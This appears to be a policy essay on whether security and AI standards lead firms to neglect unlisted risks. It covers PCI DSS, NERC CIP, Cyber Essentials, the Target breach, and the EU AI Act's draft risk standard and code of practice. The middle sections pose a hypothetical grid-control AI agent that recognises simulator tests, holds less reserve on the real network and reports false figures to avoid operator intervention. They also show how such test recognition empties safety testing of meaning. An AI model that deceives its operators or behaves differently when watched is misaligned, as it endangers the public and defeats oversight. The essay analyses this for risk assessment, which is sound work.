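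Most of the evidence comes from schemes outside EU product law. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every business that handles card payments. NERC CIP is a set of compulsory security standards for the North American power grid. Cyber Essentials is a UK government certificate for organisations of any size.

Firms have strong reasons to satisfy these schemes, even though none gives presumption of conformity the way the EU's security standards for radio equipment can. A business that breaks the payment-card rules can be fined $5,000 to $100,000 a month, and may lose the right to take cards if its non-compliance leads to a breach. The maximum fine under NERC CIP is $1 million a day. A UK supplier may need a Cyber Essentials certificate to win a government contract.

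### Three ways to lose the card numbers

If a shop gets its PCI DSS certificate in the spring and loses its customers' card numbers in the autumn, at least three different things could have gone wrong.

1. A listed control was not in place. The standard required the shop to change the default passwords on its equipment, and nobody did.
2. The attack came from outside the standard's scope. The thieves got in through the staff rota system, which the standard ignored because it held no card numbers.
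3. The standard named the wrong threats. It had detailed rules about stolen receipts, but the thieves put malicious software on the tills.

The unchanged password was on the list, so that breach is not evidence about unlisted risks. The rota system and the malicious software were not on it, so it is reasonable to ask whether the certificate led the shop to ignore them.

A certificate is weaker evidence than one might expect that the listed controls are in place. Most online shops are too small to need a visit from an assessor, so they fill in a questionnaire and pay a scanning company to test their website from outside. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scanners by building a working online shop with 35 planted flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of these remotely, and the rules required the shop to fix 26 of those before it got a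 certificate.

The researchers tried six scanning services, four of them approved by the council that runs the standard, and fixed only the flaws each service required them to fix. All six then certified the shop with major flaws still in place. The most thorough scanner found 21 of the 29 flaws, and seven remained on the site it certified. The least thorough, which was not on the approved list, found seven and required fixes for only three. Some services detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have been an automatic failure, but certified the shop anyway.

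Rahaman and colleagues then ran lighter checks on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon suggesting that only 32.4% of organisations fully complied in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023. The 2023 figure may be unusually low because organisations were preparing for a new version of the standard.

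When a certified shop loses card numbers, investigators should first check whether it was following the standard. If it wasn't, the remedy is better enforcement, and a longer list of requirements would not have helped.

### What could go wrong under perfect compliance

Stevens and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that every organisation complied perfectly and asking what could still go wrong. They examined PCI DSS, Publication 1075 (the US tax agency's rules for protecting tax records) and one of the NERC CIP standards.

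Six researchers, with an average of about 14 years' experience in digital security, first went through Publication 1075 line by line. Each worked alone and recorded any phrase that could lead to poor security if an organisation followed it to the letter. They then compared their findings and kept only the issues on which they all agreed. Smaller groups audited the other two standards. The researchers found 148 issues in all, and gave each a root cause and a level of risk based on its probability and severity.

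| Root cause | What it means | Tax records | Payment cards | Power grid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data vulnerability | Following the rule would expose sensitive data | 37 | 7 | 1 | 45 |
| Under-defined process | The rule leaves out details that a secure process needs | 27 | 29 | 20 | 76 |
| Ambiguous specification | Readers could interpret the rule in different ways, some of them unsafe | 14 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
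| Unenforceable control | Nobody could enforce the rule as written | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All issues | | 81 | 46 | 21 | 148 |

Publication 1075, for example, creates a data vulnerability by letting technicians restore a backup without checking whether an attacker has infected it. The power-grid standard's update process is under-defined because it requires companies to install security updates but not to try them on a test system first. In 2008, an untested update shut down a nuclear power plant. Publication 1075 is also ambiguous, since it requires a review after any "significant change" without defining the term. Its rules on guards and badges are unenforceable for staff who work at home.

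Four experts who worked with the standards then assessed 49 of the issues. They confirmed 36 from their own environments or experience, judged 10 plausible elsewhere and rejected three. The researchers gave priority to the most serious issues, so the experts assessed 25 of the 28 rated high risk or above but only 24 of the other 120. The share confirmed is therefore not a rate for the whole set. Results also differed between standards. The grid expert confirmed only one of the nine issues he assessed and called seven plausible. He pointed out that other standards in the NERC CIP set cover some of what the one he assessed leaves out.

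PCI DSS safeguards applied only to the part of a company's network that held card data, so a company could pass with no security on the rest. An attacker could then break into a poorly defended computer elsewhere on the network and move from there to the card data. Stevens and colleagues thought such an attack would seldom succeed, because several things would have to go wrong at once, but they rated its severity as critical. They recommended extending the standard to the whole network, and the group writing version 4 told them it had already made that change.

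Other gaps may last longer. The researchers contacted the tax agency nine times in three months and received only automated replies. Two organisations that catalogue software flaws told them compliance documents were outside their remit.

Most of the 148 issues, though, are not unlisted risks. Where a process lacks a step or a rule is vaguely worded, the standard usually covers the danger but handles it badly, like the 24-hour test for toys that swell in water. PCI DSS, for instance, listed malicious software as a threat but relied on antivirus programs alone to stop it. Other rules were outdated. Publication 1075 required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write the new ones down near their desks. Stevens and colleagues thought this rule forced organisations into a worse decision than they might have made on their own.

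### Did anyone stop at the end of the list?

The researchers assumed that organisations did only what the standards required, so their audit shows that the lists are incomplete but not that anyone treats them as complete. The experts' comments are better evidence of how people behave, and they are mixed. All four had seen auditors use the documents as line-by-line checklists, but the grid expert had audited some facilities that followed the standard exactly as written and others that went beyond it.

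New York City's officials went beyond Publication 1075. They rejected one issue because the city encrypts whole tax records, while the standard leaves some names in them unprotected. The city also had a board that reviewed every request to install software, and a system that raised an alert whenever a new device joined the network.

The penalties might discourage firms from taking extra precautions. PCI DSS told assessors to check two wireless-security measures only if a company had them, so a company could avoid failing those checks by not having the measures. On the power grid, a company that takes extra precautions may discover that it has been breaking a rule, and NERC can fine it even if it reports the violation itself. The grid expert also said that most owners are unwilling to send their security logs to a separate system, partly because they could be fined over that system too. The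 standard requires only 90 days of logs, though some intruders stay hidden for years.

These firms would have a reason not to look for other risks even without presumption of conformity, as would managers who fear that a memo about a hazard will end up in court.

### Target

A real breach can involve several failures at once. In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from Target, a large American retailer. An assessor had certified that September that Target complied with PCI DSS. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses because Target had not finished its own investigation, so some details are uncertain.

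The attackers started with Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor that could log in to Target's network for billing and project management. They apparently stole its login details by sending it infected emails. They entered Target's network on 12 November, and by the end of the month they had infected most of the tills with software that copied unencrypted card data from memory.

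Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server around 28 November. Another system, made by the security company FireEye, sent urgent alerts from 30 November, when the attackers installed software for moving the stolen data out. Target's security team did not react, and had not allowed the FireEye system to delete such software automatically. The attackers began moving the data out on 2 December, so a quick response to the first alerts might have prevented the theft. Target's managers learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Justice Department contacted them.

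| What happened | Which failure it was |
|---|---|
| The attackers used a contractor's login, and Target rarely asked low-level contractors for a second proof of identity | Probably outside the standard's scope. PCI DSS required a second proof for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system was not technically part of one |
| They may have moved through the network using a software product's default account | A listed control was not in place, if this is what happened. PCI DSS told companies to remove or change such accounts |
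| They installed new software on the tills | Possibly a listed control that was missing or did not work. PCI DSS required companies to monitor critical system files |
| Nobody acted on the alerts | None of the three. Target had looked for this kind of attack and found it |

There is less reason to think the standard named the wrong threats. The FBI had known since 2011 of software that copies card data from memory, and Visa had warned retailers about it twice in 2013.

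The Target breach is therefore weak evidence of crowding out. It does illustrate the problem of scope. Target told its investors that the assessor had certified only "the portion of our network that handles payment card information", and the attackers entered through another part. But the company had bought systems that could detect the attack, and its own security staff had reportedly warned about weaknesses in the tills. The certificate may have made managers less likely to listen to those warnings, but the Senate Commerce Committee staff give no evidence that it did.

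### Time spent on proof

*The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct testimony about how compliance competes with other security work. It draws on interviews with 22 people in the United States who had worked with the NERC CIP standards for an average of 15 years. Nineteen had implemented the standards, eight had audited companies and eleven had helped to draft standards (most had held more than one of these roles).

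All 22 said that the standards give the industry a baseline of security. One called them "the best of what is out there". Seventeen thought fines were essential to make companies comply, and twelve thought the existing fines were too weak a deterrent.

They all also said that preparing for an audit takes a lot of time. One knew of a company that had spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. Sixteen said that some utilities take people away from operations and maintenance to prepare, and ten thought the security benefit did not justify the effort. Nine described mock audits, in which staff rehearse their answers to an auditor's questions.

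Part of the burden comes from a zero-tolerance policy. Utilities must check for new security updates every 35 days and document the review, and missing a single update is a violation. Suppliers often do not say which of their updates concern security, so staff have to work it out. One interviewee said this was probably the industry's biggest waste of time.

This testimony fits the multitask model's prediction for tasks that compete for the same hours. However, utilities spend much of that time proving that the listed controls are in place rather than working on the controls. If they could collect the evidence automatically, they would get those hours back without shortening the list. The EU's presumption of conformity might also be less of a burden than NERC's audits, since firms would have to do less to argue that they comply.

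The interviewees volunteered, and most of the questions were about difficulties, so complaints were likely to come up. Most interviewees had also worked on the side that bears the cost of complying. Sahin and colleagues did not measure how utilities spent their time before and after the standards became compulsory in 2008. Without the standards, some of the people who now gather evidence might have looked for new kinds of attack instead, but some might not have had a job in security.

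The interviews are better evidence that a list can end up covering the wrong threats as it ages. Sixteen people warned that detailed rules become insecure if nobody updates them. The password rule, for example, still required a mix of character types, which ruled out the longer, simpler passphrases that security specialists now recommend. One drafter said a new standard could take two to four years to take effect.

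Twelve interviewees also said that auditors' praise for going beyond the rules meant little to companies unless it came with a tangible benefit. A utility therefore needs its own good reasons to look for unlisted attacks, such as avoiding a blackout.

### The case against crowding out

The most favourable evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014. The scheme covers only five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, control of user accounts, malware protection, and security updates. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews its answers. The higher level adds independent testing.

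The government designed the scheme to protect against common attacks that use widely available tools, and tells organisations that advanced, targeted attacks call for further measures. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* concluded that the controls seem to work well against the threats they were designed for.

The list is still incomplete, even for attacks that begin in ordinary ways. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) drew fault trees for 45 real breaches and marked each point where a control could have stopped the attack. The five controls could have stopped most attacks early. Once attackers were further inside, organisations also needed measures such as back-ups, staff awareness, and logging and monitoring. Badva and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify every necessary control in advance when threats keep changing. ISO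 wrote a process standard for medical devices for much the same reason.

Organisations certified under the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme do not seem to stop at its five controls. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) commissioned from a consultancy, surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Among users, 76% said they had taken preventive measures beyond the five controls, such as additional training or paying testers to attack their systems. Users also rated their concern about becoming a victim at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never been certified. One would expect users to be less concerned than the other group if certification made them complacent.

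The survey does contain some signs of risk. It found that 91% of users said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected against common attacks, and for 53% it was apparently their only external check on security. Those organisations would have no other outside assessor to tell them if their confidence was misplaced.

The survey also indicates that a process for managing risks does not guarantee that a firm will cover the basics, a problem that short lists can help with. Of 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, is closer to a process standard than to a list of controls. The group is small, and some of these organisations may have had good reasons for leaving a control out.

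DSIT cites insurers' data from 2022 suggesting that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same cyber insurance policy. In a 2024 speech, the UK's cybersecurity minister put the difference at 92% and said the government could now prove that the scheme improves security.

At face value, even the lower figure leaves little room for crowding out. Suppose a group of uncertified organisations makes 100 claims a year, 80 from attacks that the five controls address and 20 from other attacks. A similar group of certified organisations would make only 20 claims in all. Even if the controls had stopped all 80 listed attacks, claims from other attacks could not have risen above the original 20. The 20% fall in injuries at certified American workplaces was too small to rule out such a rise.

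The argument is weaker if unlisted attacks are rare to begin with. If they had caused only 5 of the 100 claims, they could have quadrupled without pushing the total above 20. The number of claims also doesn't measure their size, and one targeted attack could cost more than many ordinary ones.

A more serious problem is that organisations choose whether to get certified. DSIT acknowledges that certified organisations may have been more security-minded to begin with, and those organisations thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the certificate. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held one in early 2024. That is fewer than 1%, so the group could easily be unusual. About 31% of large private businesses had a certificate, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. Insurers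 may therefore have been comparing careful organisations with careless ones, so the minister's claim of proof was too strong.

About 35% of users first got a certificate mainly because government contracts required it, so they are less likely than the volunteers to have been unusually keen on security. If these organisations also did more about unlisted attacks than similar firms without such contracts, selection would be a less convincing explanation. Researchers would still need to check that the contracts had not imposed other security duties.

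## What do Europe's standards for high-risk AI ask firms to look for?

No company can yet claim a presumption of conformity for the way it searches an AI system for hazards, because the European standard on AI risk management is still a draft. The first standard the Commission has cited under the AI Act covers quality management.

### What the first cited standard covers

EN 18286 sets requirements for an AI provider's quality management system, the procedures, responsibilities and records a firm uses to control its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (July 2026) presented it as the first standard to support the AI Act. It became applicable on 14 October 2026 after the Commission published a decision in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

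Providers could easily overestimate how much the presumption of conformity covers. In the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 40(1) gives high-risk systems the presumption only for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which make up Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk AI. It doesn't cover the duty to have a quality management system, which is in Article 17, in Section 3. The European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies also ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15.

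Even so, the Commission seems to think that a standard can give a presumption for Article 17. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for this purpose. It decided against it, partly because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act. The annex to EN 18286 reportedly links that standard to Article 17(1) and to part of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. Of these two articles, only Article 11 is in Section 2, so on a literal reading of the 2024 wording the presumption would cover only part of the technical documentation requirements.

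Neither reading would help a provider that missed a hazard. Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the risk management system described in Article 9, so EN 18286 can at most support a presumption that a firm has one. The quality of the search is a matter for Article 9, and the standards bodies are writing a separate standard for that, prEN 18228. (The letters "pr" mark a draft.)

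### A late draft and a postponed law

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to a 2025 paper from the Council of the European Union. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin.

The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for public enquiry in May 2026. At this stage anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to a national standards body (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Greece closed its enquiry on 30 June (ELOT, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), and Germany's ran from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standard as under development.

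A draft European standard normally goes through an enquiry, revision and then a formal vote. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI standards could go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote. If prEN 18228 takes that route, national bodies will not vote on the revised text, including any changes to its examples of hazards.

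The EU postponed the high-risk duties because the standards were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act in July. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The first date is a delay of 16 months, and the risk management duties themselves did not change (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

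The postponement also makes it harder to learn from comparing firms' hazard files from before and after the Commission cites the risk management standard. If the Commission cites it before December 2027, most providers will have had no legal duty to produce a file before the citation.

### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that its system can pose to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use it for its intended purpose. The provider must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and any other risks that appear in data collected after sale. It must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, inform the people who will use the system, and ensure that any remaining risk is acceptable.

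The article does not list any hazards, so the duty covers deception and loss of control if a provider could reasonably have foreseen them and they could harm someone.

The draft standard turns the duty into a process much like the one ISO sets out for medical devices. It requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

### An agent on the power network

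Suppose a company sells an AI agent that runs part of a regional power network. The agent switches lines, charges batteries and starts backup generators, and human operators can overrule it. Its purpose is to keep the supply steady at low cost.

In the simulator, the agent always keeps enough generation in reserve to cope with the loss of a line. On the real network, it lets the reserve run down on evenings when power is expensive and reports figures that give the operators no reason to step in. Nobody designed the agent to treat the two settings differently, but it learned to do so in training. The simulator penalised a thin reserve every time. Later training on records from real networks rarely did, because lines seldom fail, but it counted every intervention by an operator against the agent.

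This is deception, because the operators believe something false and that belief helps the agent keep costs and interventions down. It is also a modest loss of control, because the operators can't reliably correct a problem they can't see.

The AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, which would include this agent. For that category, the provider assesses its own product without a notified body, so no outside assessor will read the file before the sale and have a chance to catch a problem the provider's engineers didn't think of.

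**Setting the criteria.** The provider starts by deciding how much risk is acceptable. It might write that the agent may cause no more than one serious power cut in ten years, but nobody has ten years of data on a new agent. A better criterion would be that operators can always see the true reserve and take back control within five minutes. The provider can choose either criterion, but the second works whatever the cause of the trouble, like the slope test for the log splitter.

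The draft's definitions of purpose and misuse direct attention mostly towards people. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means using the system outside its intended purpose, as a result of foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The mention of other AI systems is useful because it could lead the provider to ask what happens when its agent bargains with one that runs a neighbouring network.

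The operators use the power agent as intended, and the danger comes from what it does during that use. Article 9 covers this risk because it arises in normal use. But a team that takes the headings as prompts could still examine the risks from careless operators and hackers without considering the agent's own conduct.

The draft has a separate clause on identifying characteristics of the system that relate to risk, and this is probably the best place to catch the problem. A diligent provider would record that the agent acts on its own, learned partly from live data, could probably tell a simulator from a real network, and writes the reports that operators use to judge it. Anyone who considered these facts together would have good reason to ask whether the reports might be wrong when it matters.

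**Hazards.** The draft then requires the provider to connect each hazard to a possible harm through a risk scenario and a hazardous situation. The power agent might produce this chain:

| Term in the draft | What a provider could write |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent holds less reserve on the real network than in tests and reports more than it has |
| Risk scenario | On a cold evening, the reserve runs low and a line fails |
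| Hazardous situation | Homes lose power, and some of them contain medical equipment |
| Harm | A patient on a home ventilator dies |

The last row is necessary because the draft concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to critical infrastructure counts only when it can affect one of those three.

A provider would be wise to describe the hazard as "the agent misreports the reserve" without specifying the cause. A faulty sensor and a deceptive model would call for much the same protection, and the engineers may never agree on which they have. Deception is still worth listing as a possible cause, because simulator tests would probably reveal a broken sensor but might miss a deceptive model.

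### What 3,000 quiet days prove

The provider can judge the severity of the risk reasonably well from past power cuts. To estimate the probability, it would naturally run the agent in the simulator and count failures.

If the agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each day, independent of other days, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 simulated days without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). So if it does get through them, the provider can be fairly confident that its daily failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

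The calculation assumes that the agent behaves in the same way in the simulator and on the network. If it can recognise some tests, those tests tell the provider nothing about its behaviour in use. Let *n* be the number of test days, *s* the share of them that the agent can't tell from real use, and *p* its daily chance of failure on the real network. The chance that the tests reveal no failure is then at least:

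(1 − *p*)^(*sn*)

If the agent recognises 99% of the simulated days, *s* is 0.01 and only 30 of the 3,000 days count. Thirty clean days can rule out a failure rate of one day in ten, but not a much lower one, while the provider thinks it has ruled out a failure every three years. If the agent recognises every test, *s* is zero and a million more simulated days would not help.

The provider doesn't know *s*, but it could estimate it roughly by writing a simple program to sort simulated data from real data. If the program is right 99% of the time, it would be rash to assume that the agent can't do as well.

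The provider could also look for a difference in behaviour without waiting for a failure. It could connect the agent to a live network for two months, let it propose actions while humans carry them out, and compare the reserve it proposes with the reserve it holds in the simulator under similar conditions. An average of 12% in the simulator and 9% on the live network would be alarming even if there were no blackouts. The draft's clause on testing in real-world conditions could accommodate such a trial. The agent might behave differently again once the operators stopped checking every proposal, so the provider would need to repeat the comparison later.

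The standard may not lead a provider to this test. The draft defines testing as activities "to facilitate discovery and evaluation of properties", and this problem requires discovery. But Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider defines in advance. If the provider chose power cuts and cost as its metrics, the agent would pass.

Providers take the "generally acknowledged state of the art" into account when deciding whether a system is suitable for sale. A note in the draft describes this as what people currently accept as good practice, which need not include scientific research that is still experimental. If methods for detecting an agent that recognises tests count as experimental, a provider could also argue that it had no need to use them.

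That argument might fail in court if a power cut injured someone, because the product liability directive's defence for undiscoverable defects depends on scientific knowledge, not on common practice.

### Controls that don't depend on the cause

Once the provider has found the hazard, the rest of the process works fairly well. Under Article 9, design changes come first, and the provider has several good ones to choose from. It could give the operators their own meters, so that they don't rely on the agent's reports. A simple controller without AI could start a generator whenever the metered reserve drops below a fixed level. The provider could also let the agent run only a few lines at first. None of these measures requires anyone to prove that the agent deceives people.

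The draft has a clause called "Completeness of risk control". The matching clause in the medical device standard covers only whether the firm has dealt with the dangerous situations it has already identified. If the AI clause works the same way, a file that omits the agent's conduct could pass.

Article 9(3) limits the whole duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the design or development of the system, or by supplying adequate technical information. If the company built its agent on another developer's general-purpose model, which is subject to separate duties, it might say that it can't reasonably remove a hidden tendency from a model it did not train. That would be a weak excuse here, because independent meters and a backup controller are part of the system's design and would reduce the risk even if the tendency remained.

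The limit matters more for risks that build up across many users. If forty networks bought agents based on the same model, one unusual weather pattern might make all the agents fail at once. Or operators might, after some years, forget how to run a network by hand. The provider could warn its customers about both risks, but one firm's design can only do so much to reduce them. The provider would therefore have a stronger argument that such risks fall outside Article 9. Yet they are among the more plausible ways people could lose control of an important system.

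The limit in Article 9(3) is also somewhat circular, because a provider can't know whether design would reduce a risk until it has identified the risk. The limit is therefore not a good reason to leave a risk out of the search, although it may be a reason to stop working on the risk afterwards.

### Monitoring an agent that writes its own reports

The draft requires the provider to collect information after the sale, review it and act on it. This monitoring is the main protection against hazards that nobody foresaw, and Article 9 requires providers to evaluate other risks that the data reveal. Monitoring also helps with the weakness in testing, because the real network is the only place to see how the agent behaves in use.

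But the provider has to collect the right data. Logs made up of the agent's own reports will show a healthy reserve every evening, so the logs need to include readings from meters that the agent cannot affect. The draft refers providers to a companion standard on logging, which is also unfinished. It calls the companion "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but the companion's own draft from the same month, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has only "Logging" in its title.

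The provider also needs its own rule for investigating events too minor to count as serious incidents. The draft takes its definition of a serious incident from the AI Act, and for critical infrastructure the incident must cause "a serious and irreversible disruption". The definition also covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. An hour without power that does no serious harm would probably not count, and an evening of false figures with no power cut almost certainly would not. Both events would reveal the problem while it was still easy to fix.

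### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the committee's working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Smaller firms have good reason to prefer rules that are clear and cheap to follow over an open-ended search for hazards, but the group's leader can't dictate its text.

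People disagree about who has the most influence over the standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission answered that, in a questionnaire the committee ran that March, more than half of the experts represented civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. Both could be right, because a minority can do most of the drafting and a headcount doesn't show whose wording ends up in the final text.

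Outsiders can't check either claim. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed an expert, but not who employs that expert. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of the group that is writing the risk management standard, and the Commission replied that it does not receive them directly. If an expert had proposed an example about AI systems that behave differently when tested and colleagues had rejected it, the public would have no way to find out.

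The Commission named the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and Algorithm Audit as examples of civil society organisations that take an active part in the standards work. Other members may well know a great deal about deception and loss of control. Still, a committee will tend to list the hazards that its members work on, and several of the organisations taking part work on discrimination.

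Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions, which her office publicised two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

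Greater transparency would let more people notice a missing hazard before a standard is published. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as excluding drafts and any standard it has not yet cited, so people gain a firm right to read a standard rather late.

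### An open process or five pages of examples

As written, prEN 18228 addresses much of the worry about crowding out. It contains a process for finding hazards, and its examples are in an annex marked "informative", so they do not limit the search. A provider that only checked its power agent against the annex would not be following the standard. It also could not claim a presumption of conformity based on the examples, because, as the JRC brief explained, guidance can't support one.

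The examples may matter more in practice than their status suggests. The draft's clause on identifying hazards is about two pages long, while the annex of examples is about five. An engineer short of time will probably start with the annex. JTC 21 also plans a technical report titled "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management", according to Portail Qualité's list of its work. The report might be excellent, but many firms will use it as a checklist because of its title.

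The Commission's own review could have a similar effect. The Commission assesses finished standards against criteria it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under these criteria, a standard should "leave no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the firm's competence or resources.

Those criteria suit a guard on a log splitter, but they fit a search for unknown hazards badly, because two good teams will find different things and their results depend heavily on their competence and time. The draft contains a clause on the competence of personnel, so the committee has not treated the last criterion as an absolute ban. But when the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of its main concerns was the level of detail in the technical requirements. Committee members who want their text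 cited have a reason to write clauses that an assessor can tick off.

No provider has yet had to use the standard, so it's too early to know which account is right. That will probably depend on whether a firm's staff already know about deceptive behaviour. Staff who do would find the power agent's problem at the characteristics step or earlier.

The Berlin checklist study suggests that, for a firm without such staff, one line in the annex about systems that behave differently when tested could be more useful than all the mandatory clauses. The free sample of prEN 18228 ends in the definitions, before the annex, so it does not show whether the annex has such a line. DIN sells its German and English edition from €173.40.

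Whether a provider gets the presumption of conformity after an incomplete search depends on another annex, the single-page Annex ZA, which will state how far the standard covers Article 9. If it contains the same limit as the annex to the European medical device standard, the power agent's provider will have to show that its actual search was adequate.

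## Do the rules for the most capable models cover deception and loss of control?

The company that sells the power agent may have built it on another developer's general-purpose model. If that model learned to mislead its overseers, the same tendency could turn up in every product built on it, including products that the high-risk rules don't cover. Those rules depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and assisting in surgery. A general-purpose model can help with all of these and thousands of other jobs, so it has no single purpose to list.

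The AI Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk. Under the legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

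Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't name deception or loss of control. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, which announced that enforcement would start on 2 August 2026, included loss of control among the risks that providers must address.

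### A code that gives no presumption

Article 55(2) gives a presumption of conformity to providers that follow a harmonised standard, with the same limit as in Article 40. EN 18286 concerns high-risk systems, so it gives no presumption for Article 55.

Until a harmonised standard exists for these duties, providers may rely on a code of practice under Article 56 of the Act. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* was published in July 2025, and independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of its part on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method must show the Commission that it is adequate.

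Samwald and colleagues wrote that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A provider that follows it has a recognised way to show compliance but still bears the burden of proof, unlike a provider that follows a cited standard. The difference may be smaller in practice, because if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives reports in the order the Code sets out, its staff will probably ask most of their questions in that order too.

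### Where deception fits

Every provider that follows the Code must assess four named risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people

The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its examples of how this could happen include self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and deception.

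The Code treats deception as a possible cause of loss of control and as one of the means of harmful manipulation, but not as one of its four named risks. It also lists the ability to deceive among the model capabilities that can create systemic risk, and the tendency to use that ability harmfully among model propensities. The Code therefore does draw providers' attention to deception.

The glossary also defines deception broadly, as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. It expressly includes cases where a model detects a test and deliberately performs worse. The definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require proof that the model intended to deceive, but it could also cover a model that is merely consistently overconfident. A provider may spend much of its effort on ordinary errors if it reads the definition broadly, or wait for evidence of a motive that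 it will never get if it reads it narrowly.

### Searching for a fifth risk

The Code also requires providers to search for systemic risks beyond the four. For example, a provider's new model might give financial advice to 20 million Europeans. If it tends to give people in similar positions the same advice, several million of them might sell the same investments on the same day when markets fall.

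The provider starts with five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code requires it to draw on a long set of examples, which include public mental health, the environment, concentration of power and economic security. The provider must also consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific advisers. So an accident at one developer should lead the others to ask whether their models could do the same thing.

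**Studying the candidates.** Next, the provider considers the nature and sources of each possible risk. The Code includes a non-exhaustive list of 37 potential sources, from the ability to operate autonomously to the number of people who use the model. The problem with the savers gets worse as more people use the model, could develop within hours, and could trigger other problems in the financial system. All three features count towards treating it as systemic.

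The provider then has to decide whether the risk meets the legal definition of a systemic risk. It could reasonably decide that savers rushing to sell on the model's advice does not. A much weaker model with 20 million users could cause the same rush, so the risk may not be "specific to" the most advanced capabilities. On the other hand, people might follow the model's advice only because it is so capable. The definition leaves room for both answers. The provider has to assess the four named risks, however, whether or not it thinks they meet the definition.

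If the provider keeps the risk, it must develop scenarios, gather information, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model after release. It must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. This is a good requirement, but it applies to risks the provider has already identified. Open-ended testing for cyberattacks might reveal a different danger by chance, and the provider would then have to go back and add it.

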